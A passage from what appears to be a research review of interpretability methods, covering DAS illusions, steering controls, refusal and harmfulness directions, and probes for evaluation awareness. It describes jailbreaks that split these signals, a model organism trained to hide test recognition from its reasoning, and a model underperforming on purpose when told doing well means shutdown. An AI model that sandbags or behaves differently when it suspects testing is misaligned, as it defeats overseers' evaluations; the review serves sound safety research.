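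| Along (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third number only | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second numbers, both replaced | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

The direction (1, 1, 0) combines a number that varies with the input but has no effect on the output and a number that affects the output but does not vary across inputs. When we patch along this direction, the first number determines the size of the patch and the second changes the output to 5, the same result as if the direction carried the input. Makelov and colleagues call the first part disconnected and the second dormant, and they call the apparent success an interpretability illusion.

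They report the same pattern in GPT-2, an early language model, on sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store and the text ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the next word should be "Mary". DAS found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names, in a part of the model that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. DAS also found a direction for the same information elsewhere in the model, and that direction passed further tests, so the method can also find real structure.

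Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks distribute information. They also object to the test for illusions, which repeats the patch using only the part of the direction that affects the output of the next weights, and counts the direction as illusory if the effect is much smaller. For the third number in the small network, this part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test counts the direction as illusory even though it does carry the input.

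This counterexample holds only if the readable part of the direction is not rescaled. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales that part to length 1, and they expect this to make the rejection more severe. But the rescaled patch gives hidden numbers of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the test accepts the correct direction. It also accepts the misleading direction, (1, 1, 0), because the readable parts of the two directions point the same way. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and the correct one only 20%, so neither version of the test distinguishes them in this network.

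Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patches in the part of the model where Makelov and colleagues found the illusion switched the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the sentences. Makelov and colleagues measured how much the patches narrowed the gap between the two names' scores, which can happen without changing the answer.

A better test is to compare a direction's effect with the effect of replacing the whole activation that contains it. In the last row of the table, replacing the first two numbers completely has no effect, so the network was not passing the input through them, even if a direction within them changes the output. Copying a whole activation involves no training, so it transfers only what the network computed. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) apply this comparison generally in *Whose Effect Is It?* and find that directions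 learned by DAS usually have a larger effect than the whole activation that contains them.

Geometry explains how patching part of an activation can have more effect than patching all of it. Suppose that changing the input moves an activation by (1, 0), and that the output depends on the sum of the two numbers. Copying the whole activation raises the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) moves the activation by about (0.854, 0.354) and raises the output by 1.21. The remainder of the change, (0.146, −0.354), would have lowered it by 0.21. The effect is larger because the patch also moves the second number, which the change of input doesn't affect. A training objective that rewards larger effects will favour such directions.

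Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models. At the last activation before the output, copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. DAS with its usual objective exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, and its effect was typically 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, so that it penalised any departure from the effect of changing the input, the median departure fell to 3%.

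The excess may occur because the whole activation contains a second feature that partly cancels the first. In some number tasks, the two sentences also had different nouns, such as "senators" and "minister". The excess was about as large with pairs that differed only in number, so the different nouns did not cause it.

The excess was also common at earlier points in the computation. In six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. In one movie review, copying the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of changing the input, while copying along the learned direction had 86%. Most of that excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz froze the attention weights, which set how much each token's computation draws on the others. Copying along the learned direction had made the last token draw more heavily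 on the verb.

A large effect from a learned direction is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that direction. An effect that matches the whole activation's isn't strong evidence either if the researchers trained the direction to match it. At 4,300 locations, copying only the learned direction had a significant positive effect, but copying the whole activation did not. Most of these effects were small, but a researcher who used only DAS would have concluded that the network carries the property at those locations.

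### Controls for interventions

Steering a model in a random direction by an equal amount shows how much of an effect any disturbance of that size would cause. When Srivastav steered Qwen 3.5-2B from English towards Chinese, 99.4% of the characters in its output were Chinese, compared with 2.7% after a random push of the same size. The contrast is smaller for less stable behaviour. When Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards saying that they didn't know, the models abandoned 44%, 30% and 18% of the wrong answers they had given inconsistently. With random directions that had equal side effects, the figures were 7%, 9% and 1%, so part of the apparent effect in the first two models came from the instability of the answers. A direction trained on scrambled labels, like the one Eftekharizadeh used, is a stricter control.

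Measuring unrelated outcomes shows what else an intervention changed. Srivastav gave the steered model 200 science questions. Accuracy fell from 92% to 80.5% with moderate steering, mostly because some answers were not in the required format. Among correctly formatted answers, accuracy was 92.5%. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) measured whether text stayed coherent when models were steered towards topics such as chess or snow. Successful interventions often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. The choice of unrelated outcome matters because two interventions that disturb ordinary text equally may disturb a particular task by very different amounts.

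Testing an intervention at several strengths shows whether its effect grows with strength and at what point the model breaks down. With strong steering, Srivastav's model used Chinese in its answer to every science question but never gave a valid final answer. Measuring only the output language would have made this result look perfect. To compare methods, researchers should make each one change the activation by the same amount, because the same multiplier can produce a small change in one method and a huge one in another.

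Researchers should also check whether the altered activations stay within their normal range. In the small network, the patch along (1, 1, 0) set the second number to 2, although that number is 0 for every possible input. Recording each number's usual range would have exposed the problem. In a real model, every number may be within its range even if no input produces that combination, so researchers should also compare the whole altered activation with activations from ordinary text. Activations near the end of a model seem especially sensitive. In all 20 of Srivastav's sweeps through every layer of a model, strong enough steering in late layers made the text repetitive or otherwise degenerate.

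Even copying a real activation from one input to another can create an unusual combination, because the rest of the network still has activations from the second input. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, in one model, copying the activations at two words had about 120% of the effect of changing the whole input.

### Models trained to have a known property

Grammatical number is convenient to test, but it has little in common with evaluation awareness. Researchers can build a closer test case by training a model to have a property like evaluation awareness and to reveal when it is present. Such a model is called a model organism, after the animals biologists use to study processes that are hard to observe in humans.

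In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognises a test. They first trained it on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional company whose "X100" models follow this rule. They then trained it not to mention the test or the rule in its reasoning. Finally, they used a system prompt to tell the model that it was an X100.

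They tried to change how often the marker appeared, either by adding a sentence to the system prompt or by steering along a mean-difference direction built from pairs of prompts about testing and deployment. The table gives the percentage of answers with the marker.

| Inputs | Neither | Told it is a test | Steered towards testing | Told it is not a test | Steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
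| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 90.6 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.2 | 83.3 | 62.6 | 0.9 | 37.9 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The prompts moved the marker more than the steering vectors did, but the direction may still capture much of the model's evaluation awareness. Donnelly and colleagues limited the strength of steering to avoid damaging the model's performance, and a sentence in a prompt has no strength that can be matched to it. The prompt also gives the model a much easier problem, because a model told that it is being tested only has to apply the rule it learned, without recognising the test for itself.

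The choice of opposite value mattered too. The marker stayed on 98.3% of the exam questions when the model was told that it was deployed, but disappeared from almost all of them when it was told that this was not a test. The steering direction contrasted testing with deployment, and a deployed model can still be taking a test, which may partly explain why steering had so little effect on exam questions.

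Because the marker labels individual answers, Donnelly and colleagues could also test methods for detecting recognition that the model doesn't mention. They built ten probes and two other kinds of detector from the original Qwen model and applied them to the trained model before the marker appeared. Across four sets of prompts, the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.66 and the best detector overall had 0.72. Even some high scores were suspect, because on BBH, whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the marker with an AUROC of 0.97.

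These poor results could come from flaws in the marker as well as in the detectors. On EvalAwareBench, one of the four sets, the model left out the marker in 29% of cases even when the prompt said that it was being tested. In simulated work tasks designed to tempt models into misconduct, it left the marker out 99.6% of the time. A missing marker therefore doesn't show that the model failed to recognise a test, and a detector that correctly identified recognition in those cases would be scored as wrong.

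Researchers can partly test whether a trained-in property resembles one that arises naturally. Donnelly and colleagues compared the marker with the original model's reasoning about the same prompts, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The marker agreed moderately with remarks that a prompt looks like a test question (0.42), but was slightly less common on prompts where the reasoning included a suspicion that someone was testing the model's intentions (−0.09). For example, such suspicions appeared in the original model's reasoning on 14% of the harmful requests, while the trained model used the marker on only 5%. The training data may have caused this mismatch. Its only test prompts were ones that already produced the marker, so training on them would have reinforced whatever cues the model was already using.

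In an earlier model organism, the right answer is more certain but the property is less natural. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add type hints, optional labels in Python code, during tests but not in deployment. As Donnelly and colleagues describe it, the model also treats any contact with a certain fictional evaluation company as a test. The researchers therefore know when the model should recognise a test, and steering it towards deployment reduced the type hints, which shows that steering can suppress behaviour that depends on this recognition. But a model that has learned to react to a company's name may represent testing more simply than one that infers it from an implausible scenario.

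Success on a model organism is best read as showing that a method can work on at least one version of the property. Failure is informative only if the labels are good and the organism's property resembles the natural one. Training several organisms on different cues would make both results easier to interpret. If a direction suppressed the trained behaviour whether the model relied on exam formats, a company's name or suspicious intentions, it would be less likely to represent just one of those cues.

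## Steering experiments that separated harmfulness from refusal

The refusal direction is probably the clearest case of researchers learning what a crude proxy measures by using it. They found the direction in 2024 with a simple contrast, and many assumed that it represented harmfulness. Experiments in 2025 showed that it represents something narrower and that harmfulness has a separate direction.

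### One contrast with two explanations

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones, both read at the end of the prompt, just before the reply. According to the summary in *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), adding this direction made many open models refuse harmless requests, and projecting it out made them stop refusing harmful ones.

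These results don't show what the direction represents. A well-trained model declines nearly all plainly harmful requests and answers nearly all harmless ones, so the two sets of requests differ both in whether the model judges them harmful and in whether it is about to decline. The mean difference can mix these two properties, as it mixed service and food in the restaurant reviews. The two properties almost always match, whereas the opinions of service and food differed in at least 10% of cases.

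Steering doesn't help separate harmfulness from refusal when researchers measure only whether the model refuses. Steering it towards declining makes it refuse directly, and steering it towards judging the request harmful also makes it refuse, because it refuses whatever it judges harmful. Researchers have also chosen different names for directions found with the same method. Arditi and colleagues call theirs a refusal direction, while *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) calls its own a harmfulness direction.

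### Harmful requests accepted and harmless ones refused

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where harmfulness and refusal do not occur together. They studied chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at two token positions: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after fixed markers that the chat format adds to every request. The network has processed the full request at both positions. But when the researchers deleted the markers, the models refused harmful requests much less often, which suggested that refusal develops at the markers.

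The researchers sorted plainly worded requests into four groups, according to whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. In two of the groups, the model behaved as expected, refusing harmful requests or accepting harmless ones. The other two groups were harmful requests it accepted and harmless requests it refused. At each position, the researchers checked which of the two expected groups the activations for these exceptions were closer to.

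| Exceptional group | Closer at the end of the request to | Closer at the end of the prompt to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | refused harmful requests | accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | accepted harmless requests | refused harmful requests |

The activations cluster by harmfulness at the end of the request, but at the end of the prompt they cluster by what the model does next. Zhao and colleagues also tried the neighbouring tokens, but the last token of the request was the only one where both exceptional groups clustered by harmfulness in every model.

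They point out another explanation for the last column. A model might accept a harmful request because it has come to misjudge the request as harmless by the end of the prompt. The activations there would still represent the model's judgment of harmfulness, but that judgment would be wrong. Decoding the same requests further could not rule this out, because the model's final judgment and its behaviour would agree in every case.

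The researchers then built two directions from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, taking the harmfulness direction from the end of the request and the refusal direction from the end of the prompt. According to Zhao and colleagues' conference slides, the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1 in Llama 2, so the same crude contrast produced nearly perpendicular directions at the two tokens.

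A low cosine similarity is weak evidence that two directions do different things. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) shows that perpendicular directions may not be independent under intervention, since later layers can combine them. In all three models, steering along either the harmfulness or the refusal direction made the model refuse harmless requests, so the two still looked like the same property by the usual measure.

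### A question that reverses the refusing answer

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which judging a request harmful and giving a refusing answer would lead to opposite replies. In their reply inversion task, they described a request to the model, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request, which normally leads to a refusal, should therefore lead to the agreeable word, and a harmless request should lead to the word that resembles a refusal.

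The two hypotheses now make different predictions. Adding the direction should produce "Certainly" if it represents harmfulness and "No" if it represents an inclination to refuse. The table uses the examples from the slides.

| Request | Answer before steering | Change | Predicted if the direction means "harmful" | Predicted if it means "refuse" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | add harmfulness direction | Certainly | No | Certainly |
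| Make a cake | No | add refusal direction | Certainly | No | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | subtract harmfulness direction | No | Certainly | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | add refusal direction | Certainly | No | No |

The harmfulness direction matched the first hypothesis both times, and the refusal direction matched the second. The second row would be poor evidence alone, because the answer would also have stayed "No" if the push had done nothing. The last row shows that the push does have an effect, because it made the model deny that a request for a bomb could cause harm, the opposite of what a stronger impression of harm should do.

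The two experiments together rule out more explanations than either does alone. If the harmfulness direction merely made agreeable words like "Certainly" more likely, that would explain its two rows in the table. But it should then also make models more willing to answer ordinary harmless requests, such as how to bake a cake, and instead it makes models refuse such requests.

The same kind of test could show whether a direction for true answers represents truth or an inclination to answer 1. Zhao and colleagues could run their test without defining harmfulness because they needed only two rough ideas of what the direction might represent and a situation in which those ideas implied different results. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the result supports a claim about interventions but doesn't establish the full mechanism behind a model's refusals.

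### What the refusal direction turned out to mean

On the online forum LessWrong, a commenter on Zhao and colleagues' summary noticed that the "refusal rate" in the reply inversion task was the rate of answering "No". Because "No" is an answer to the question and a true refusal would be declining to answer, the commenter thought this might undermine the claim that the direction governs refusal.

One of the researchers replied that "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does. It makes the model produce words with a refusing meaning, and the context determines which words. If the question didn't demand one of two answers, the researcher expected some replies to decline to answer and others to say something like "No". So what researchers had called refusal includes at least two things, a decision to decline and a tendency to produce refusing words, and these experiments don't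 separate them.

The harm signal persisted in several cases where refusal failed. Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. Zhao and colleagues also report that the harm signal hardly changed when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. They used the signal to build a detector, which classifies a request by whether the activation at its end is closer to the harmful or the harmless group. On requests that had used persuasion to get past Qwen2, the detector was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe text.

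Zhao and colleagues describe this signal as the model's "belief" that a request is harmful. They measure it with another crude proxy, whether an activation is closer to the harmful or the harmless group. Reply inversion partly supports their description, because changing the harmfulness direction changes the model's answers about harm. The experiment doesn't test whether the model would keep that judgment if a user objected, or rely on it in a longer plan.

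### Attempts to repeat the result

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the harmfulness half of the reply inversion test on newer models. Steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of the judgments in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But in a stricter test that matched the steering strength and used random directions for comparison, the harm direction reversed none of Llama's judgments and even shifted its replies towards "safe", so Reblitz-Richardson relies only on the Qwen result. An earlier test had found no effect, which the paper attributes to the steering strength.

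The basic finding therefore has support from more than one group, but the effect varies in strength and reliability across models. The steering failure in Llama-3.1-8B doesn't show that this model lacks a separate representation of harmfulness, because the direction may have been poor for steering even if it was good for detection.

Reblitz-Richardson also shows that the choice of examples can easily hide the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the refusal direction at the end of the request had a similarity of 0.977 with the harm direction. Reblitz-Richardson calls this result close to tautological, and so weak evidence that refusal depends on harm, because the two directions came from overlapping sets of examples. The similarity was 0.49 inside the model's written reasoning, where the examples overlapped less.

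### Jailbreaks that separate the two signals

Chua and colleagues extended the comparison to all layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In Llama, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and most different in layers 20–28. A researcher who looked only at layer 12 might have concluded that harmfulness and refusal were a single property.

They then measured three kinds of successful jailbreak. The table shows the pattern at layer 27 of Llama, before the model starts its reply.

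| Prompts | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | high | high |
| Plain harmless requests | low | low |
| DAN, which asks the model to play a character | high | low |
| PAIR, which rewrites the request in innocent terms | lower than for harmless requests | high |
| CodeAttack, which disguises the request as code | low | low |

DAN and PAIR separated the harmfulness and refusal signals in opposite ways, which is hard to explain if both directions measure the same thing. The separation was less clear in Qwen because both attacks scored moderately to highly on both directions.

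In the PAIR result, the model complied even though the signal along the refusal direction was high. This shouldn't happen if the direction represented a firm decision to decline. The direction may instead represent one influence on the reply, which other information can outweigh.

Chua and colleagues also built harmfulness and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's replies. During successful DAN and PAIR attacks, the harmfulness signal was high again, including in cases where it had been low before the reply. They conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it. This is plausible, but their example of a harmless reply recommends books on Roman history, while the harmful one starts to explain how to make a bomb. A direction built from such replies could detect dangerous subjects rather than harmfulness. Asking a question about the reply, like the one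 in the reply inversion task, would help to determine which it detects.

Chua and colleagues say that the harmfulness and refusal directions separate during the reply in all five model families they tested, but the degree of separation varied. In Qwen, the similarity between the two directions was 0.69 at layer 27, compared with 0.27 in Llama. They describe Qwen's pattern as closer to a single axis.

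The HARC method trains a model so that harmful requests activate both the harmfulness and refusal directions. If jailbreaks succeed because one signal is active without the other, this training should make them fail more often. Averaged over four kinds of attack, the success rate fell from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen. CodeAttack's success rate fell least, from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama, which fits the explanation because neither signal was high to begin with.

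However, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, without using the directions, also lowered the average success rate in Llama to 15.7%, but it made the model refuse many more harmless requests than HARC did (23.9% against 3.5% on one test). HARC's training also includes a term that keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones, so we can't tell from this comparison alone how much of the benefit came from linking the two directions.

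### Whether harmfulness is one property

Separating harmfulness from refusal allowed researchers to study harmfulness on its own. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do.

Researchers can also tell the categories apart with a linear probe. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained one to assign harmful requests to ten categories, and its AUROC ranged from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate speech. The average was already 0.903 after the model's first block of layers, so much of the information probably comes from the subject and vocabulary of the request. The result therefore doesn't show that the model makes ten separate judgments about harm.

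Vocabulary affects refusal. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, found that words associated with harm shift the activations just before the reply along a particular direction, whatever the request means. In eight models, steering along this direction raised and lowered refusal more than steering along random directions did. Adding one word associated with harm to a harmless prompt could make the model refuse.

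These results suggest that the harmfulness direction might instead respond to dangerous-sounding words. The harmless requests that models wrongly refused are some evidence against this. If the models refused them because of alarming words, a direction for such words should have grouped them with harmful requests, but at the end of the request they were closer to other harmless requests. A direct test would use pairs of requests with the same alarming words but different purposes.

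Harmfulness may also differ from moral wrongness. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3-7B with pairs of similar requests, such as one about embezzling an employer's money and one about managing it honestly. The experiment copied part of the activation from one request to the other and measured what share of the full effect this produced on two internal scores, one for refusal and one for moral judgment. The copied part contained 1 to 16 directions from a set built by contrasting moral with neutral texts.

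| Moral directions copied | Share of effect on moral judgment | Share of effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. Copying the harm direction alone produced 0.33 of the full effect on refusal. In this model, refusal seems to depend on a fairly narrow signal of harm and hardly at all on the model's other representations of right and wrong. However, the experiment used only 42 pairs, and the confidence interval for an overall difference between refusal and judgment included zero.

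In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the moral directions produced 0.85 of the full effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, while the harm direction alone produced 0.59 of the effect on refusal. The phrase "the harmfulness that causes refusal" may therefore refer to different properties in different models.

The wording of the reply inversion task leaves some of these possibilities open. A toxicologist's question about lethal doses could cause harm, even though asking it isn't immoral and the toxicologist means no harm. Researchers could steer along the harmfulness direction and ask the model separately whether the request is dangerous, whether it is immoral, and whether the user has bad intentions. If steering changed only the first answer, "danger" would be a better name for the direction than "harmfulness".

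### Different refusal directions with similar effects

Refusal also has subdivisions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built directions in three models for 11 kinds of refusal and related behaviour, including refusing to help with crimes, declining requests that lack necessary information, and declining tasks the model can't do. In Gemma-2-9B, the similarities between directions were typically 0.4–0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

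Yet steering along any of the directions had almost the same effect on how often the models refused. Stronger steering increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, with nearly the same trade-off for each direction. The directions differed mainly in how they made the models refuse. Some led to replies that cited a policy, others to requests for more information. Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down with sparse autoencoders, and found a core of components shared by many kinds of refusal and others specific to particular kinds.

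The shared effect doesn't necessarily mean that refusal has a single cause. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined roughly 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, impossible or treated the model as human. The method may also have made some of the directions look more alike than they are. Ten of the 11 used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison, so anything unusual about that pool would appear in all ten.

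Measuring only the refusal rate would have hidden differences in wording, just as it hid the difference between harmfulness and refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) therefore asked Gemma-2-9B questions about itself that it already refused to answer, and added a direction for harmful content. Because the model was already refusing, any change had to appear in the vocabulary and framing of the refusal. The study compared these changes with the effects of adding random vectors of the same size.

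## Rewording experiments on evaluation awareness

Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by asking the model a different question. For evaluation awareness, rewording only the prompts that define the direction is a smaller change but has been just as informative. Larger models seem more aware of being tested than smaller ones with one wording, but less aware with another, even though the models are the same.

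### The usual measurement

Researchers usually compute a mean-difference direction from prompts that announce a test and prompts that read as ordinary use, then report how well this direction separates new test prompts from real ones.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, used this method on Llama-3.3-70B. They tried six contrasts, and the one that worked on the widest range of prompts used 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" They recorded activations for each question once with the answer meaning yes and once with the answer meaning no. They then tested the resulting direction on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which labels prompts as coming from testing or deployment. The AUROC was 0.816, against 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for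 a count of special characters. They concluded that the model represents the difference between testing and deployment. However, in the published examples "yes" is always the answer that admits awareness, so the direction may partly represent agreement.

Nguyen and colleagues also applied the direction to four sets of prompts that researchers use to test models for deception. It classified 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of them as tests, which suggests that the model represents most of these scenarios as artificial. But it also classified some real users' requests that resembled textbook maths problems as tests.

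When the researchers told the model that it was being tested and would be shut down if it did too well on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along the direction recovered less than 5% of the loss, while a message saying that the model was deployed and needn't worry about a shutdown recovered 83%. The comparison favors the message, because it also removed the model's reason to fail on purpose.

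Two later studies used the method to compare models of different sizes. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that scores rose with size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models and did not find this pattern. In the Gemma 2 family, the AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion, and in Qwen 2.5 it went up and down as size increased.

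### Thirty-six pairs of notices

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six notices that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use. Combining each test notice with each ordinary-use notice gives 36 pairs, each of which defines a direction. All the notices surrounded the same task text, so any difference between the directions came from the notices.

Noël scored the directions on the same 400 prompts that Nguyen and colleagues used. A model's score is the furthest its AUROC gets from 0.5 at any layer. The next table gives scores for four Qwen2.5 models. All three rows use the same test notice, about human supervisors watching a monitored trial. Only the ordinary-use notice changes between rows.

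| Ordinary-use notice | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| One of many requests to a production service | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private chat with an ordinary person | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report that evaluation awareness grows with size if they happened to write the first notice, and that it shrinks if they wrote the third. Over all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

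A correlation across four models can easily be large by chance. For each of the six test notices, some ordinary-use notices gave a positive trend and others a negative one, but Noël calculates that noise alone would produce this pattern 83% of the time. Splitting the 400 prompts in half and computing every trend twice gives better evidence. The trends from the two halves correlated at 0.78, which corresponds to about 0.87 for the full set, so the trend for each pair of notices should mostly reproduce on new prompts. Both halves used the same four models, so this doesn't show that other models of these sizes would follow the same trend.

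Noël repeated the experiment on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models. The correlations ranged from −0.62 to nearly +1 in Qwen3 and from −0.84 to nearly +1 in OLMo-2. In all three families most pairs gave a positive trend (58%, 67% and 83%), so the scores may tend weakly to rise with size. A study that uses a single pair would miss this tendency fairly often.

### How much the directions have in common

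Changing the notices changed the directions as well as the scores. When Noël built two directions from the same pair of notices but different tasks, their cosine similarity was 0.9995, whereas directions built from different notices had an average similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The notices almost completely determine a direction, so using more tasks would hardly change it.

A similarity of 0.37 is still far above chance, since two random directions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Noël found that 27.3% of the variance in the directions is common to all the pairs, while 39.9% depends on the test notice and 31.5% on the ordinary-use notice. These figures imply a similarity of about 0.27 between two pairs with no notice in common. The average is higher because some pairs share a notice.

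The common 27% is the most promising candidate for a direction that represents testing itself. Averaging the directions from all 36 pairs would make it easier to find, because the parts that depend on particular notices would partly cancel. If those parts are unrelated to each other, the common part would make up

0.273 / (0.273 + 0.399/6 + 0.315/6) ≈ 0.70

of the averaged direction's squared length. But what the pairs have in common needn't be testing. If all six test notices are also sterner than the ordinary-use notices, the averaged direction would include sternness, and more notices in the same style wouldn't remove it.

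### The generalizability coefficient

Psychologists use generalizability theory, which Cronbach and others set out in 1972, to divide the variance in a set of scores among its sources, including how the scores were measured. Here the sources are the models, the wordings, the test prompts and the interactions between them. An interaction between model and wording means that the ranking of the models changes with the wording. In the table above, for example, the smallest model has the lowest score in the first row and the highest in the third.

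In Noël's main experiment, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance. The models' ranking was hardly consistent across the 36 pairs. The smallest model came first on 11 pairs and the largest on 14.

The generalizability coefficient measures how well a ranking of the models would hold up if another researcher chose different wordings and test prompts. It is 1 if the ranking would stay the same and 0 if it would be worthless, and researchers conventionally want at least 0.80. The formula is

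Eρ² = M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/(kn)).

M is the variance from differences between models, W from the interaction between model and wording, I from the interaction between model and test prompts, and R from everything else. The study uses k wordings and n blocks of test prompts. Adding wordings shrinks W/k, and adding blocks shrinks I/n.

If M is set to 1, Noël's published figures imply that W is about 46, I is about 3.4 and R is about 5. The coefficients follow directly from these values.

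| Wordings | Blocks of test prompts | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 / (1 + 46 + 3.4 + 5) | 0.018 |
| 1 | unlimited | 1 / (1 + 46) | 0.021 |
| unlimited | 4, as in the experiment | 1 / (1 + 3.4/4) | 0.541 |

Collecting more test prompts, the usual response to a noisy result, barely helps here. More wordings help a lot, but even an unlimited number would not reach 0.80 for these four models without more test prompts. Noël estimates that about nine wordings would be enough if the models really differed as much as their published scores do. For the OLMo-2 models, the same calculation gives ten without that assumption.

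A low coefficient can result from similar models as well as from a bad method. If four models are about equally aware of tests, M is small and no method can rank them reliably. The coefficient was higher for Qwen3 (0.067) and OLMo-2 (0.263), partly because those models differed more. But in every family the interaction between model and wording was larger than the differences between models.

The results also depended on details that papers seldom report. Noël wrote 12 programs that fit the published description of the method but differed in choices such as whether to skip blank tokens. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source. During the project, a change in how a file encoded line breaks reversed the sign of a main result.

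### A direction with no information about tests

Noël also measured how well a meaningless direction scores. The usual direction is the average of many differences, each between an activation for a "test" answer and one for a "deployment" answer. Noël randomly reversed about half of these subtractions before averaging. This tends to cancel whatever the differences have in common, while the prompts, layers and scoring stay the same.

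This comparison used the contrast questions Manek released, with four Qwen2.5 models and two prompt formats. Across the eight combinations, the meaningless directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published values. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, and the meaningless directions averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other. One model scored clearly higher than the meaningless directions with the first format, and two different models did with the second.

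This is partly because the score takes the best of 24 or more layers and counts distance above or below 0.5, so even a useless direction will do well at some layer.

The two halves of the test prompts are also too easy to tell apart. The testing half is artificial multiple-choice questions, and the deployment half is requests from real users. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choices" in the testing half and "write" in the deployment half. So many features differ between the halves that an arbitrary direction is likely to pick up some of them. The classifier learned from labelled examples of these prompts and the probe did not, so this result doesn't show that counting words works better than a probe.

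Nguyen and colleagues' random direction scored much lower than the real one, but it was tested only at the layer that best suited the real one. The real direction's AUROC of 0.816 is 0.316 away from chance, well above the scores of the meaningless directions in Noël's small models. It might pass the same check, which Noël did not run on a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Whether the notices were too varied

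Someone could object that Noël created the problem by writing unusually varied notices, since any measurement will give inconsistent results if the prompts are strange enough. Noël replies that the correlations from both published scaling studies lie inside the range that the 36 pairs produced, so the notices are no more extreme than existing practice.

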